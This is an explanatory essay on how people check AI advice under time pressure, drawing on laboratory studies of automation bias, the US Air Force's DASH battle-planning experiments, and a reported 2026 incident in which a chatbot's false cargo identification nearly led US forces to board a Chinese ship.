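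Rushing the final decision therefore made people follow the AI less, while rushing AI-first players in the alien game made them overrely on it more. One possible explanation for both results is that people in a hurry keep the answer they already have, which is their own in a human-first workflow and the AI's in an AI-first one. If so, a tight deadline increases underreliance in the first workflow and overreliance in the second, and the better order depends on whether the hurried person or the AI is right more often.

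*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives more evidence on the AI-first order. In the study, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course, using facts such as absences and past failures, with the AI's prediction already on the screen. Each case stayed up for 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds. The researchers reversed the AI's prediction in eight cases where it was right and people had a fair chance of noticing the change. People rejected these false predictions 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% with 25 seconds. More time evidently weakened anchoring, though each person saw only two such cases at each time limit. On the other cases, people disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had.

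To use limited time where it should help most, Rastogi and colleagues then gave people 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. This resembles the break-even formula, in which checking time increases with the likelihood of a flaw. The researchers showed mathematically that the policy is best if extra time raises accuracy in low-confidence cases and lowers it in high-confidence ones, where it only leads people to overrule good predictions.

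The policy made little difference to the 479 people in the experiment. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% for every way of dividing up the time, and for people working without AI. People who got only 10 seconds in high-confidence cases agreed with the AI slightly less than people who had more time, although the researchers had expected the opposite. They suspect that the long pauses on doubtful cases made the AI seem worse than it was.

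Telling people whether the AI's confidence was low or high helped in one kind of case, when the AI was wrong and had low confidence. People who were told this were right 44% of the time, against 36% to 38% in the other groups with AI. But people who worked without AI were right in 62% of the same cases. The extra time and the warning together recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy people lost by seeing a wrong prediction.

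### Making people think before they see the advice

Advice that people should answer before seeing the AI's proposal often draws on *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), though earlier studies had also tried that order. The paper takes the idea of a cognitive forcing function from medicine, where it means something that interrupts a doctor's quick judgement and makes them think, such as a checklist or a diagnostic time-out. Buçinca and Gajos later worked on the alien puzzles too.

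The study's 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

| Finding the main source of carbohydrate | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
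|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut overreliance from 64% to 48%, but on meals the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing, so the designs seem to have made people doubt good advice as well as bad.

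The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so this experiment is weak evidence for answering first in particular. A 30-second wait or a button might work equally well, though a wait would be a poor choice in an emergency.

People also found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to give the lowest ratings for liking and trust to the designs with which they caught more of the AI's errors. A manager who chooses software by user ratings could therefore choose the version with which users miss the most errors. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly improved results on the full task, which included choosing a replacement, only for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Those who enjoy it and those who don't both got better at finding the carbohydrate.

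### Pathologists with ten seconds

All of these participants were lay people, but a more recent experiment tested 28 pathology professionals. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked them to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the professionals repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown.

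The AI reduced the pathologists' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The countdown also increased their reliance on the AI from 0.49 to 0.55, on a scale from 0 for ignoring the AI to 1 for adopting its estimate. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) gives the same reliance figures, apparently from the same experiment, and reports that the pathologists' confidence hardly changed, at 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it.

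Pathologists need to know whether tumour cells make up at least 25% of a sample, because some genetic tests are unreliable below that. In 38 of 560 estimates (7%), someone whose first estimate was on the correct side of this threshold followed the AI's estimate to the wrong side. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without. The average error in those cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4), but the difference could be chance because there were so few cases.

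The AI moved people to the right side of the line only 29 times, so although it improved the average estimate, it apparently did slightly more harm than good for decisions that depend on which side of the line an estimate falls. Some of the 38 reversals might have happened anyway, because people's estimates vary when they repeat a task two weeks later. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how many.

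In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that pathologists relied on the AI less if they were more experienced or had been more confident in their unaided estimates. As in the alien puzzles, time pressure increased reliance on the AI, and people differed in how much they relied on it. But the paper also cites earlier research in which people under time pressure relied on automated advice less, so time pressure doesn't always have this effect.

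### From alien patients to emergency rooms

Swaroop and colleagues had emergency doctors in mind, but their players had an easier job. All the information was on the screen, so players didn't have to decide whether to examine the patient again or wait for a blood test. The AI's reason was easy to verify, and the aliens didn't get sicker when treatment was late. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that the pathologists' countdown was artificial too, because in practice pathologists feel pressure from the number of samples waiting, not from a timer on each one.

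Expertise could change the results in either direction. The puzzles were new to everyone, so players probably had to reason deliberately whichever order they worked in, and Swaroop and colleagues think this may have reduced the benefit of answering first. An experienced doctor often recognises a condition at a glance, so answering first may take her less time than it takes a player who has to work through eight rules. But her quick answer may also be wrong, and she may defend it if she is in a hurry.

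The AI's error rate also matters. Players in the alien game saw bad advice often enough to be reminded to check, and 20 minutes of play can't show how a doctor's checking would change over months of using software that is rarely wrong. None of these timed experiments used a language model. The players saw one line from the AI, but a language model may give a page of fluent reasoning, which is too much for a doctor to read in ten seconds.

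People short of time are more strongly influenced by an AI answer already on the screen, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to other settings. It appeared with lay people and with pathologists, on three different tasks. The size of the effect in an emergency room, or among military planners under stress, is much less certain. Whether it does harm depends on how the hurried person's own judgement compares with the AI's. Rushed players in the alien task did worse alone than the AI did, but an emergency doctor who remains more accurate than the software under pressure would do worse by following it.

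The steps of an emergency plan don't all have to wait for the same check. A doctor can give oxygen at once and use the next minute to find out whether the patient is allergic to the proposed antibiotic. Players of the alien puzzle had to commit to a single medicine, so their results can't show how much time checking steps separately would save or how many errors it would catch.

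## Air Force planners and machine-generated courses of action

Commanders in combat may have even less time than emergency doctors, and they usually choose among several courses of action that their staff has prepared. In experiments that began in 2025, the US Air Force had software do parts of the staff's work in seconds. It has published figures for the software's speed, and some for the quality of its plans, but none for how many of the software's mistakes people caught.

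### What a course of action contains

A course of action sets out who does what, where and in what order to achieve the commander's aim. In Henley's official Air Force article, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team behind the experiments, gives the example of a bomber that may be able to approach its target from several directions. Each approach has its own risks and needs its own support, such as refuelling, reconnaissance or attacks on enemy air defences.

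Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, describe how a staff normally gets from an order to a decision. The staff starts with mission analysis, working out what the unit has to achieve and what limits it. In their example, a battalion has to take a hill and a road. The ridges run across its path and favour the defenders, while the road runs in the direction of the attack. The staff develops several plans from this analysis and tests each in a wargame against the enemy's most likely plan. It then compares the results, and the commander chooses. A mistake in the mission analysis affects every plan built on it, so comparing the plans won't reveal the mistake.

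A course of action also has to pass four tests, which *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) includes in its instructions to an AI planner. It has to be feasible with the time, space and resources available, acceptable in its costs and risks, suitable for the objective, and clearly different from the other plans. A reviewer can apply the first three tests to one plan at a time, but the last requires comparing every pair of plans, which means three comparisons for three plans and 45 for ten.

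The person who checks a plan may not be the one who approves it. An air battle manager, who directs aircraft and weapons during a fight, has no authority to order a cyber attack. Ohlund explains in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that the battle manager's job is to package the options for a general. The general may then assume that somebody has already checked them.

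### Weapons for targets in DASH-1 and DASH-2

The Air Force calls the experiments DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each two-week event in Las Vegas, software companies build planning tools with help from air battle managers, who then try them in a simulated conflict. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* explains that in DASH-1, in April 2025, the task was to decide which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against something on the battlefield. The Air Force claimed that AI made these decisions seven times faster without adding mistakes.

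In July 2025, DASH-2 dealt with choosing the best available weapon system for a target. That September, Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people made three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools made ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But some of the AI tools' plans weren't viable.

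The flaws were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for a target in cloudy weather, when cloud can block the heat the sensor needs to detect. Such a plan doesn't look wrong on its own, so the reviewer has to think to check the weather. Claude blamed the short development time and expected later versions to account for such factors.

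The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gave a more positive account. It reported that the software was about as accurate as people and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

Both accounts can be true. If people's own plans were often flawed, software could match their accuracy and still propose plans that wouldn't work. Neither account gives the human error rate. But at the same error rate, 30 times as many options would include 30 times as many flawed ones. A tool that produces 6,000 solutions for 20 problems offers about 300 per problem. If 90% of them are valid, a planner could still choose one of the other 30 by mistake.

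The department reported that a single change to one company's algorithm would have raised the validity of its tool's recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so at least two-thirds of the faulty recommendations had the same cause. A reviewer who knows about such a fault can check every plan for it. Without that knowledge, a reviewer may be reassured by the similarity of ten plans that all fail to account for clouds.

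The accounts also differ on speed. Breaking Defense calculated from Claude's figures that AI produced plans about 400 times faster. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Ohlund said sixteen times, and one airman said the unaided process had taken about 10 minutes. The two figures may be based on timing different things.

The tools in DASH-2 ranked their recommendations and often gave reasons, which made battle managers more confident, according to DefenseScoop. One battle manager, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, liked that software could suggest weapons and sensors he wouldn't have thought of, such as satellites in place of a reconnaissance aircraft. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. He may therefore be least able to check the suggestions that add most to his own plan.

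### The 97% and the 48% in DASH-3

DASH-3, in September 2025, moved on to whole courses of action. American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged, and protecting a disabled Navy ship. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid, while 97% of the best AI tool's plans were. Henley quotes Ohlund as saying AI systems could generate plans in under a minute.

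The gap is large, but Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The 97% is the score of the best of six companies' tools, while the 48% covers the human planners in general. The Air Force article gives no scores for the other tools. Picking the top scorer also favours lucky tools. If six equally good tools each had an 85% chance of getting a plan right, and each made 30 plans, the highest score would average about 93%.

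The scenario was deliberately unfamiliar to the people. Most had trained for air operations, but they had one hour to solve problems that also involved other kinds of forces. One junior participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The organisers put the people under stress to make conditions realistic. Because the companies' software had no clearance for classified networks, the people worked with unclassified approximations of the systems and data they normally use.

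Everyone received about 20 pages of documents, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. People forgot or misremembered some of this information, while the best software didn't. But the company behind the winning tool had first standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The result therefore reflects both the software and this preparation, which somebody would have to repeat in a war whenever the data changed.

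These conditions partly explain why the people did poorly, but the comparison still has some value because the scenario was new to the software too, and a real war would also be stressful and unfamiliar. The result is better evidence about hurried people working outside their specialty than about an experienced staff planning a familiar kind of operation.

Weather also matters, given what went wrong in DASH-2. The simulation couldn't fully include it, so the organisers added events such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund said weather "wasn't a primary focus", although a colleague told SIGNAL Media that it was important to include. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that the software would now reject an infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

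Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps that the Air Force's model requires for an executable plan. If software did all 13, and each step independently had a 97% chance of being right, all of them would be right only about 67% of the time. Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use.

### Reviewing ten plans made in eight seconds

Software that makes plans in seconds gives people more time to check plans, but also more plans to check. In DASH-2, software produced ten plans in eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes, a difference of 15 minutes and 52 seconds. The Air Force hasn't published how long a review takes, but if we assume two minutes per plan, a person could use the time saved to review seven of the ten and nearly finish an eighth.

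| Assumed time to review one plan | Plans reviewed in the time saved | Time to make and review all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 | 10 min 8 s |
| 2 minutes | 7 | 20 min 8 s |
| 5 minutes | 3 | 50 min 8 s |

Somebody should review the three human plans too. At two minutes per review, making and reviewing them takes 22 minutes, so the staff would get ten reviewed machine plans about two minutes sooner than three reviewed human ones. If each review takes longer than about 2 minutes 16 seconds, the human plans are ready first. Faster software would hardly help, because even if it wrote the ten plans in one second, the reviewer would finish only seven seconds earlier.

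A battle manager would need 10 hours per problem to spend two minutes on each of the roughly 300 solutions the tools produced. She would read the top of the ranked list instead, so the quality of the ranking matters more to her than the average quality of the 300.

She could also spend all her time on one plan. In the break-even model's starting case, where λ is 0.1, a two-minute check finds 18% of flaws and a check of nearly 16 minutes finds 80%. If 30% of plans are flawed, as with the DASH-2 tool before its fix, a plan that passes the two-minute check still has a 26% chance of being flawed. After the long check, the chance is 8%. (The 0.1 is invented, and a specialist who knows the weapons well might do much better.)

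Wrongly rejecting a sound plan is less harmful when the list is long, because the reviewer can take the next plan, whereas a doctor who rejects a sound treatment has to think of another herself. A reviewer with ten options can therefore be more suspicious of each one. She still needs time to find a plan that passes, and if she stops there, she gives up some of the benefit Ohlund sees in having many plans, which is keeping other options open as the battle changes.

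### Whether people caught the flawed plans

The experiments compared crews with and without software on speed, quantity and quality. To show how well crews checked the machine's plans, the Air Force would also have to report how many flawed plans they accepted and how many sound ones they rejected. It hasn't published either number for any DASH event. Researchers from its 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on the crews' performance and workload, so unpublished figures may exist.

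The participants' comments don't fill the gap. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began DASH-3 as a sceptic, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation, and said this increased her trust. She evidently noticed that these plans needed work, but a user's trust can grow even if they miss the remaining mistakes. Starting from the machine's plan is also an AI-first workflow, and hurried people in the laboratory followed bad advice more often when they worked that way.

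The DASH-3 scores also raise the possibility that people who can't produce a good plan might fail to recognise a bad one. Judging a plan is often easier than inventing one, but someone who has forgotten a missile's range won't notice that the software has misused it. The Air Force could test this by slipping flawed plans into the list and counting how many the crews approve.

The experiments of 2026 haven't settled the matter. In May, the Air Force ran a larger one called MASH, which linked three tools in a chain. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that the first tool recommends possible actions against a target, the second ranks the capabilities best suited to each action, and the third adds supporting forces. An early mistake can be harder to see at the end of the chain. If the second tool picks an infrared weapon on a cloudy day, the third may add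 tankers and jamming aircraft to support it, and the reviewer sees an elaborate plan built around the wrong weapon.

The crews in MASH acted as "expert evaluators", looking for weaknesses in the software's logic and reporting them to the developers. This checking helps improve the software, but it doesn't show how well a crew would screen the software's plans in combat. One captain said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier, or about 10 minutes each. The team had also had a week's practice, which may explain some of the speedup. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was still under way, and gave no accuracy figures.

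Another DASH followed in July. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes the lead researcher as saying a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources. The article doesn't report whether operators used those resources to find more errors. Ohlund wants future experiments to pose problems with no perfect answer. That would be more realistic, but it would also make it harder to agree on which plans are flawed.

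### Approval before or after the test

Ohlund distinguishes two roles for the person. A "human in the loop" helps build the decision, while a "human on the loop" makes only the final choices, using recommendations the computer has already sorted and prioritised. Both roles leave a person in charge, but the person on the loop sees less of what the computer discarded, so the information supplied with the plan matters more.

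COA-GPT, an early system from the US Army's research laboratory, simulated a plan only after the commander approved it. It used GPT-4 models, which are now old, so its scores matter less than its procedure. The commander described the mission, terrain and forces, and the system proposed plans within seconds. She could pick one and request changes in ordinary language before approving the final version. The system then simulated the battle and reported the results.

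Goecks and Waytowich tested this in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, in which a task force had to cross a river and seize an objective. Two rounds of human feedback raised the average score and made scores more consistent. However, the feedback was the same prepared text for every plan. For instance, it told the system to send its aircraft against the enemy's aircraft, and later to split most of its ground forces into two groups to attack the artillery. These are substantial pieces of planning, so the experiment shows that the system could follow good instructions, but not whether a commander would spot what was wrong with a particular plan.

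The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert but lost more of its own units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because it gave each unit a single command at the start, while the expert controlled the units throughout the game. A commander would want to know the likely losses before approving the plan, but in this procedure she would learn of them only after approving it. The system did explain why each plan was feasible and acceptable, but this was a self-assessment.

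In Park, Shim and Kim's proposed design, the wargame runs before the commander chooses a plan. She would see each plan's estimated chance of success, expected losses and reliability, with an explanation of where in the operation its advantages and weaknesses appear. This order is better because the results can still change her decision. However, the paper reports no trial with commanders.

The wargame is also not fully independent of the planner, because both would use the same map of enemy positions. Software would have guessed some of those positions from the terrain and the enemy's usual habits. If the map is wrong, a plan that succeeds in every simulation may still fail in reality. The design partly addresses this by drawing observed enemy units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines. A commander with two minutes could check whether the plan depends on a dashed unit being where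 the software put it.

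## A false AI-assisted report in the US military and the rule on human judgement

In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo, according to CNN. People apparently planned the operation themselves, so nobody had an AI-proposed plan to accept or reject. The officials in charge seem not to have known that the cargo identification came from a chatbot until shortly before the boarding.

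### What CNN reported

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises the rest of CNN's account. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials looked at the report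 more closely, learned that the analyst had used a chatbot, and found the mistake.

All of this comes from CNN's unnamed sources. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, four described a move to intercept the ship, but only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board and that aircraft were already in the air. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted. Even a completed boarding might have led only to a diplomatic protest. Many other outlets have repeated the story, but they rely on CNN's sources, so their reports don't confirm it.

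The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the incident. In The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a Defense Department official declines to discuss specific intelligence reports and says the department is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". Three senior Democratic senators have asked inspectors general to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* points out that the material the senators released doesn't independently establish what happened.

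CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The chatbot used classified intelligence, which suggests that it ran on a government network. The difference may be small, because a former senior official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* described the internal tools as mostly copies of commercial ones. The Pentagon has also been bringing commercial AI onto its classified networks through agreements with companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, quotes one of the stated aims, to "streamline data synthesis", which is roughly what the analyst was using the chatbot for.

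### What each person could have checked

The table reconstructs the chain from the analyst to the commander. Nobody has published the report or described exactly what each reader received, so the second column is partly guesswork.

| Person | What they probably had | A check that might have exposed the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst, after the chatbot's answer | Intelligence on the manifest, and the answer | Compare the answer with the manifest's own wording, or ask a specialist in nuclear materials |
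| Analyst, writing the report | A draft in the standard format | Look for the evidence behind each sentence of the draft |
| Officials who received the report | The finished document | Ask which source identified the cargo |
| Planners of the boarding | The report, the ship's position and the available forces | Ask for the manifest before moving any forces |
| Commander | A plan to board, and the report's conclusion | Ask who last read the original intelligence |

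The analyst was in the best position to catch the mistake. If the manifest gave a product name or a customs code, looking it up might have taken minutes. According to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*, it isn't known which checks came before the report went out, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had made a mistake.

The analyst may have checked the AI's output only lightly. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton research in which people using language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results, and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. But neither the officials' opinion nor the Wharton research was about this analyst in particular.

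The planners could have done their own job perfectly without noticing anything wrong. They could have been right about the ship's position, the weather and the number of people needed to board. As with a mistake in a staff's mission analysis, comparing several ways of boarding the ship wouldn't have revealed that there was no reason to board it.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. That may be true of the analyst, but it doesn't explain why later readers trusted the report if they didn't know a machine was involved. They trusted it because it looked like the reliable documents they were used to.

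### How the standard format hid the chatbot's part

Readers of a standard intelligence report can assume that a trained analyst has weighed the sources, so they don't have to repeat the analysis before using the conclusion. That assumption is reasonable as long as producing a report in that format requires the analysis. Once AI can put any set of findings into the format, a polished report is much weaker evidence that anyone has done the analysis.

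The reader loses the report's provenance, the record of where each claim came from and what happened to it on the way. In an invented example, suppose that 100 of every 100,000 ships examined carry nuclear components. A chatbot flags 90 of those 100, but also wrongly flags 1% of the other ships, or 999, so only about 8% of the flagged ships really carry components. The report could describe the cargo in exactly the same words if experienced analysts had identified it. An official who thinks they did might assume a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. That would mean about 10 false alarms for the same 90 correct flags, so she would put the chance that a flagged ship carries components at 90%.

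Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain, or even question, where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of the data behind it.

Labelling every such report "AI-assisted" would help less than it seems. TechRadar notes that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used GenAI.mil, the department's AI service, within five months. The label could soon appear on most reports, including those in which AI only corrected the grammar, and readers would learn to ignore it.

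Marking the individual claim would be more useful. The report on the ship could have quoted the manifest and any relevant intercepted message, and stated that a chatbot had inferred from them what the cargo was. An official could then have checked the manifest, much as the law students checking debt cases could look at a highlighted payment date. Somebody would still have to read the source, because an AI that writes the report might attach one that doesn't support the claim.

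Officials told CNN that different parts of the military use different AI tools under different instructions, with no single standard for verifying the output before somebody acts on it. The Pentagon's claim of rigorous verification could still be true of some commands. The three senators want standards that keep all AI-generated errors out of the intelligence reports the military issues. That is unrealistic for any procedure, since reports written entirely by people contain errors too. A rule requiring analysts to separate what a source states from what a chatbot inferred would be easier to enforce, because an inspector could check compliance without knowing what was on the ship.

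### Why the late check worked

Nobody has explained publicly why officials took another look, and Keating notes that CNN's account doesn't show how they discovered the error. A routine review before every boarding might have caught it, in which case the military has a safeguard that worked. Perhaps an officer found the claim odd, or somebody who knew the analyst mentioned the chatbot. If officials found the error by chance, the next false report could get through.

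We also can't infer much from the incident about how often such checks succeed. The public heard about this error because one person caught it and another told a reporter. If officials had acted on a false report in a less dramatic way, such as by watching the wrong ship for a month, they might never have learned that it was false. One source told CNN that the chatbot's false answer wasn't an isolated case, but gave no number that has become public.

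The best time to check a report is probably when somebody first suggests intercepting the ship, because the stakes are clear by then and no forces have moved. Most intelligence reports don't lead to the use of force, and an official can't know the stakes until somebody proposes to act. If 10 reports in 1,000 lead to an operation, spending an hour on each of those 10 takes 10 hours, while spending an hour on every report takes 1,000. But if the check waits until aircraft are in the air, the people doing it have little time, calling off the operation is harder than not starting it, and aircraft approaching a foreign ship can cause a confrontation before anyone boards.

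### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon's best-known rule on human control of weapons is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself, while a semi-autonomous one attacks only targets a person has selected. In September 2026, Military Times still cited the directive's 2023 version as the rule.

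The requirement doesn't specify what level of judgement is appropriate. It sets no minimum time for a decision, doesn't list what the person must know, and gives no test of whether she has really exercised judgement. Some flexibility makes sense. A ship's crew defending against a dozen incoming missiles can't consider each one separately, whereas a staff planning a strike for next week can examine every target. But the same vagueness lets a commander who reads all the evidence and a commander who reads one line both claim to have exercised appropriate judgement. (Some civil rules are more specific about what the person checking has to understand or do.)

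The wording also refers to weapons. On a plain reading, it doesn't cover software that only recommends a target or a plan, such as the tools in the Air Force's DASH experiments, unless the software is part of a weapon. A chatbot that interprets a cargo list is even further outside its scope, so the directive seems to have had no bearing on the analyst's report.

The rule on human judgement probably wouldn't have helped even if it had applied. People decided to intercept the ship, would have carried out the boarding, and called it off, so the use of force depended on human judgement at every stage. But the officials lacked a true account of the cargo, and requiring a person to make the decision doesn't guarantee that she has accurate information.

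### What an approval shows

On 16 September, two days before CNN published its story, witnesses discussed the same weakness at a hearing on military AI and human rights. The hearing was held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She also doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation fast enough to stop it.

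The ship incident only partly supports her argument. The officials had the authority to stop the boarding and barely enough time to do it, and they used both. Having to approve the boarding may even have prompted them to look again. But until then, they lacked information about where the claim came from.

The hearing opened with a story from 2004, when Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader in the Iraqi city of Kirkuk, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic, and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison got the information he needed by looking at the man's face, but officials reading a report see only what its author chose to include.

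Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, argued that policymakers should consider more than how autonomous a system is. They should also ask whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular setting, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. He said that statistical systems can give very different answers after a small change in the input, and that it can be hard to reconstruct how complex ones reached a recommendation.

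His questions fit the case of the Chinese ship better than a scale of autonomy does. The chatbot couldn't launch an aircraft or even send out its own report, so a ranking by autonomy would put it among the safest systems in the military. It was dangerous because of how it failed. A broken sensor may show an error message, but the chatbot produced a false identification that read like a true one.

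Audits normally happen after the damage, but the records they use can also help a person before she commits. An opinion article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy publication, cites the review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, which reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. If a system keeps the questions an analyst asked, the documents it used and the answers it gave, an investigator can make a similar reconstruction. An official can also read these records on the morning of the operation. She won't learn from them why the chatbot gave a wrong answer, but she may only need to see that the manifest doesn't support it.

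Several witnesses wanted the military to collect better evidence about errors. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called for reviews after operations to check whether AI-assisted systems had identified targets correctly. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved. That would be useful, but it would leave out near misses like the Chinese ship, because nobody was hurt. The Pentagon may also struggle to do this work. Its inspector general found in May that the programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data system.

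### The military case for speed

The Pentagon has a serious reason to want faster decisions. If China or another rival can find targets and respond more quickly, American forces may lose before their staff has finished checking. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an AI Acceleration Strategy that promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" and give AI to three million military and civilian personnel at every level of classification.

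The Pentagon's strategy calls for an "AI-first" force, meaning one that redesigns its work around what AI can currently do. This differs from the AI-first workflow in the experiments, because such a force could still require its commanders to judge first, or could have analysts and software read the same intelligence separately.

The argument for acting quickly is strong when a missile is approaching but much weaker for a cargo ship. A ship doing 15 knots travels 15 nautical miles in an hour, which an aircraft covers in a few minutes. Unless the ship was about to reach a port or a country's territorial waters, spending an extra hour on the manifest would probably have done the military little harm. Ignoring the report could also have been a grave mistake if it had been true, but the military could have spent an hour reading the evidence without ignoring the report.

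The War on the Rocks article accepts that militaries can't keep their present form of oversight and also get the full advantage of AI. It notes that a thousand strikes in 24 hours, a figure widely given for the start of the Iran war, leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. But that number is just a day divided by a thousand, and nobody measured how long the reviews took. Twenty teams working in parallel would have almost 29 minutes for each target, and planners may have examined many targets before the war began.

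The article proposes using AI to check targeting recommendations as well as make them, by continuously testing each one against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This could catch mistakes that a hurried person would miss. To do much good, the checking system would need the manifest as well as the finished report, because a false statement about nuclear cargo can be consistent with the rest of the report.

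Even if the identification had been correct, someone would still have had to decide whether to board. In British targeting, according to the same article, a legal adviser considers whether the military could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. Deciding whether stopping one shipment is worth a confrontation with China takes time, however fast the software is.

### What is known about AI and targeting in Iran

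Reporters have established that AI helped choose targets during the Iran war, but not how large a part it played. Two sources confirmed that the military used Anthropic's Claude in the attack, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*, but the Pentagon hadn't said exactly how. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas cites several sources who say Claude and other AI tools sifted intelligence and flagged potential targets for commanders.

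AI may not have caused the campaign's worst known mistake. On the first day, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. US military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible, but the Pentagon hasn't released its findings. Air Force Times reports that, according to people briefed on the preliminary findings, Central Command created the coordinates from outdated intelligence. It also reports that lawmakers were still waiting to hear whether a person had verified the target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame human error.

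Whether a person or an AI selected the school, somebody could have checked the record against newer evidence. The building had once been inside a naval compound, but a wall had separated the two by 2016, and the school had its own website. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He also said targeting had declined as a career field over two decades, so there may have been too few people trained to do it.

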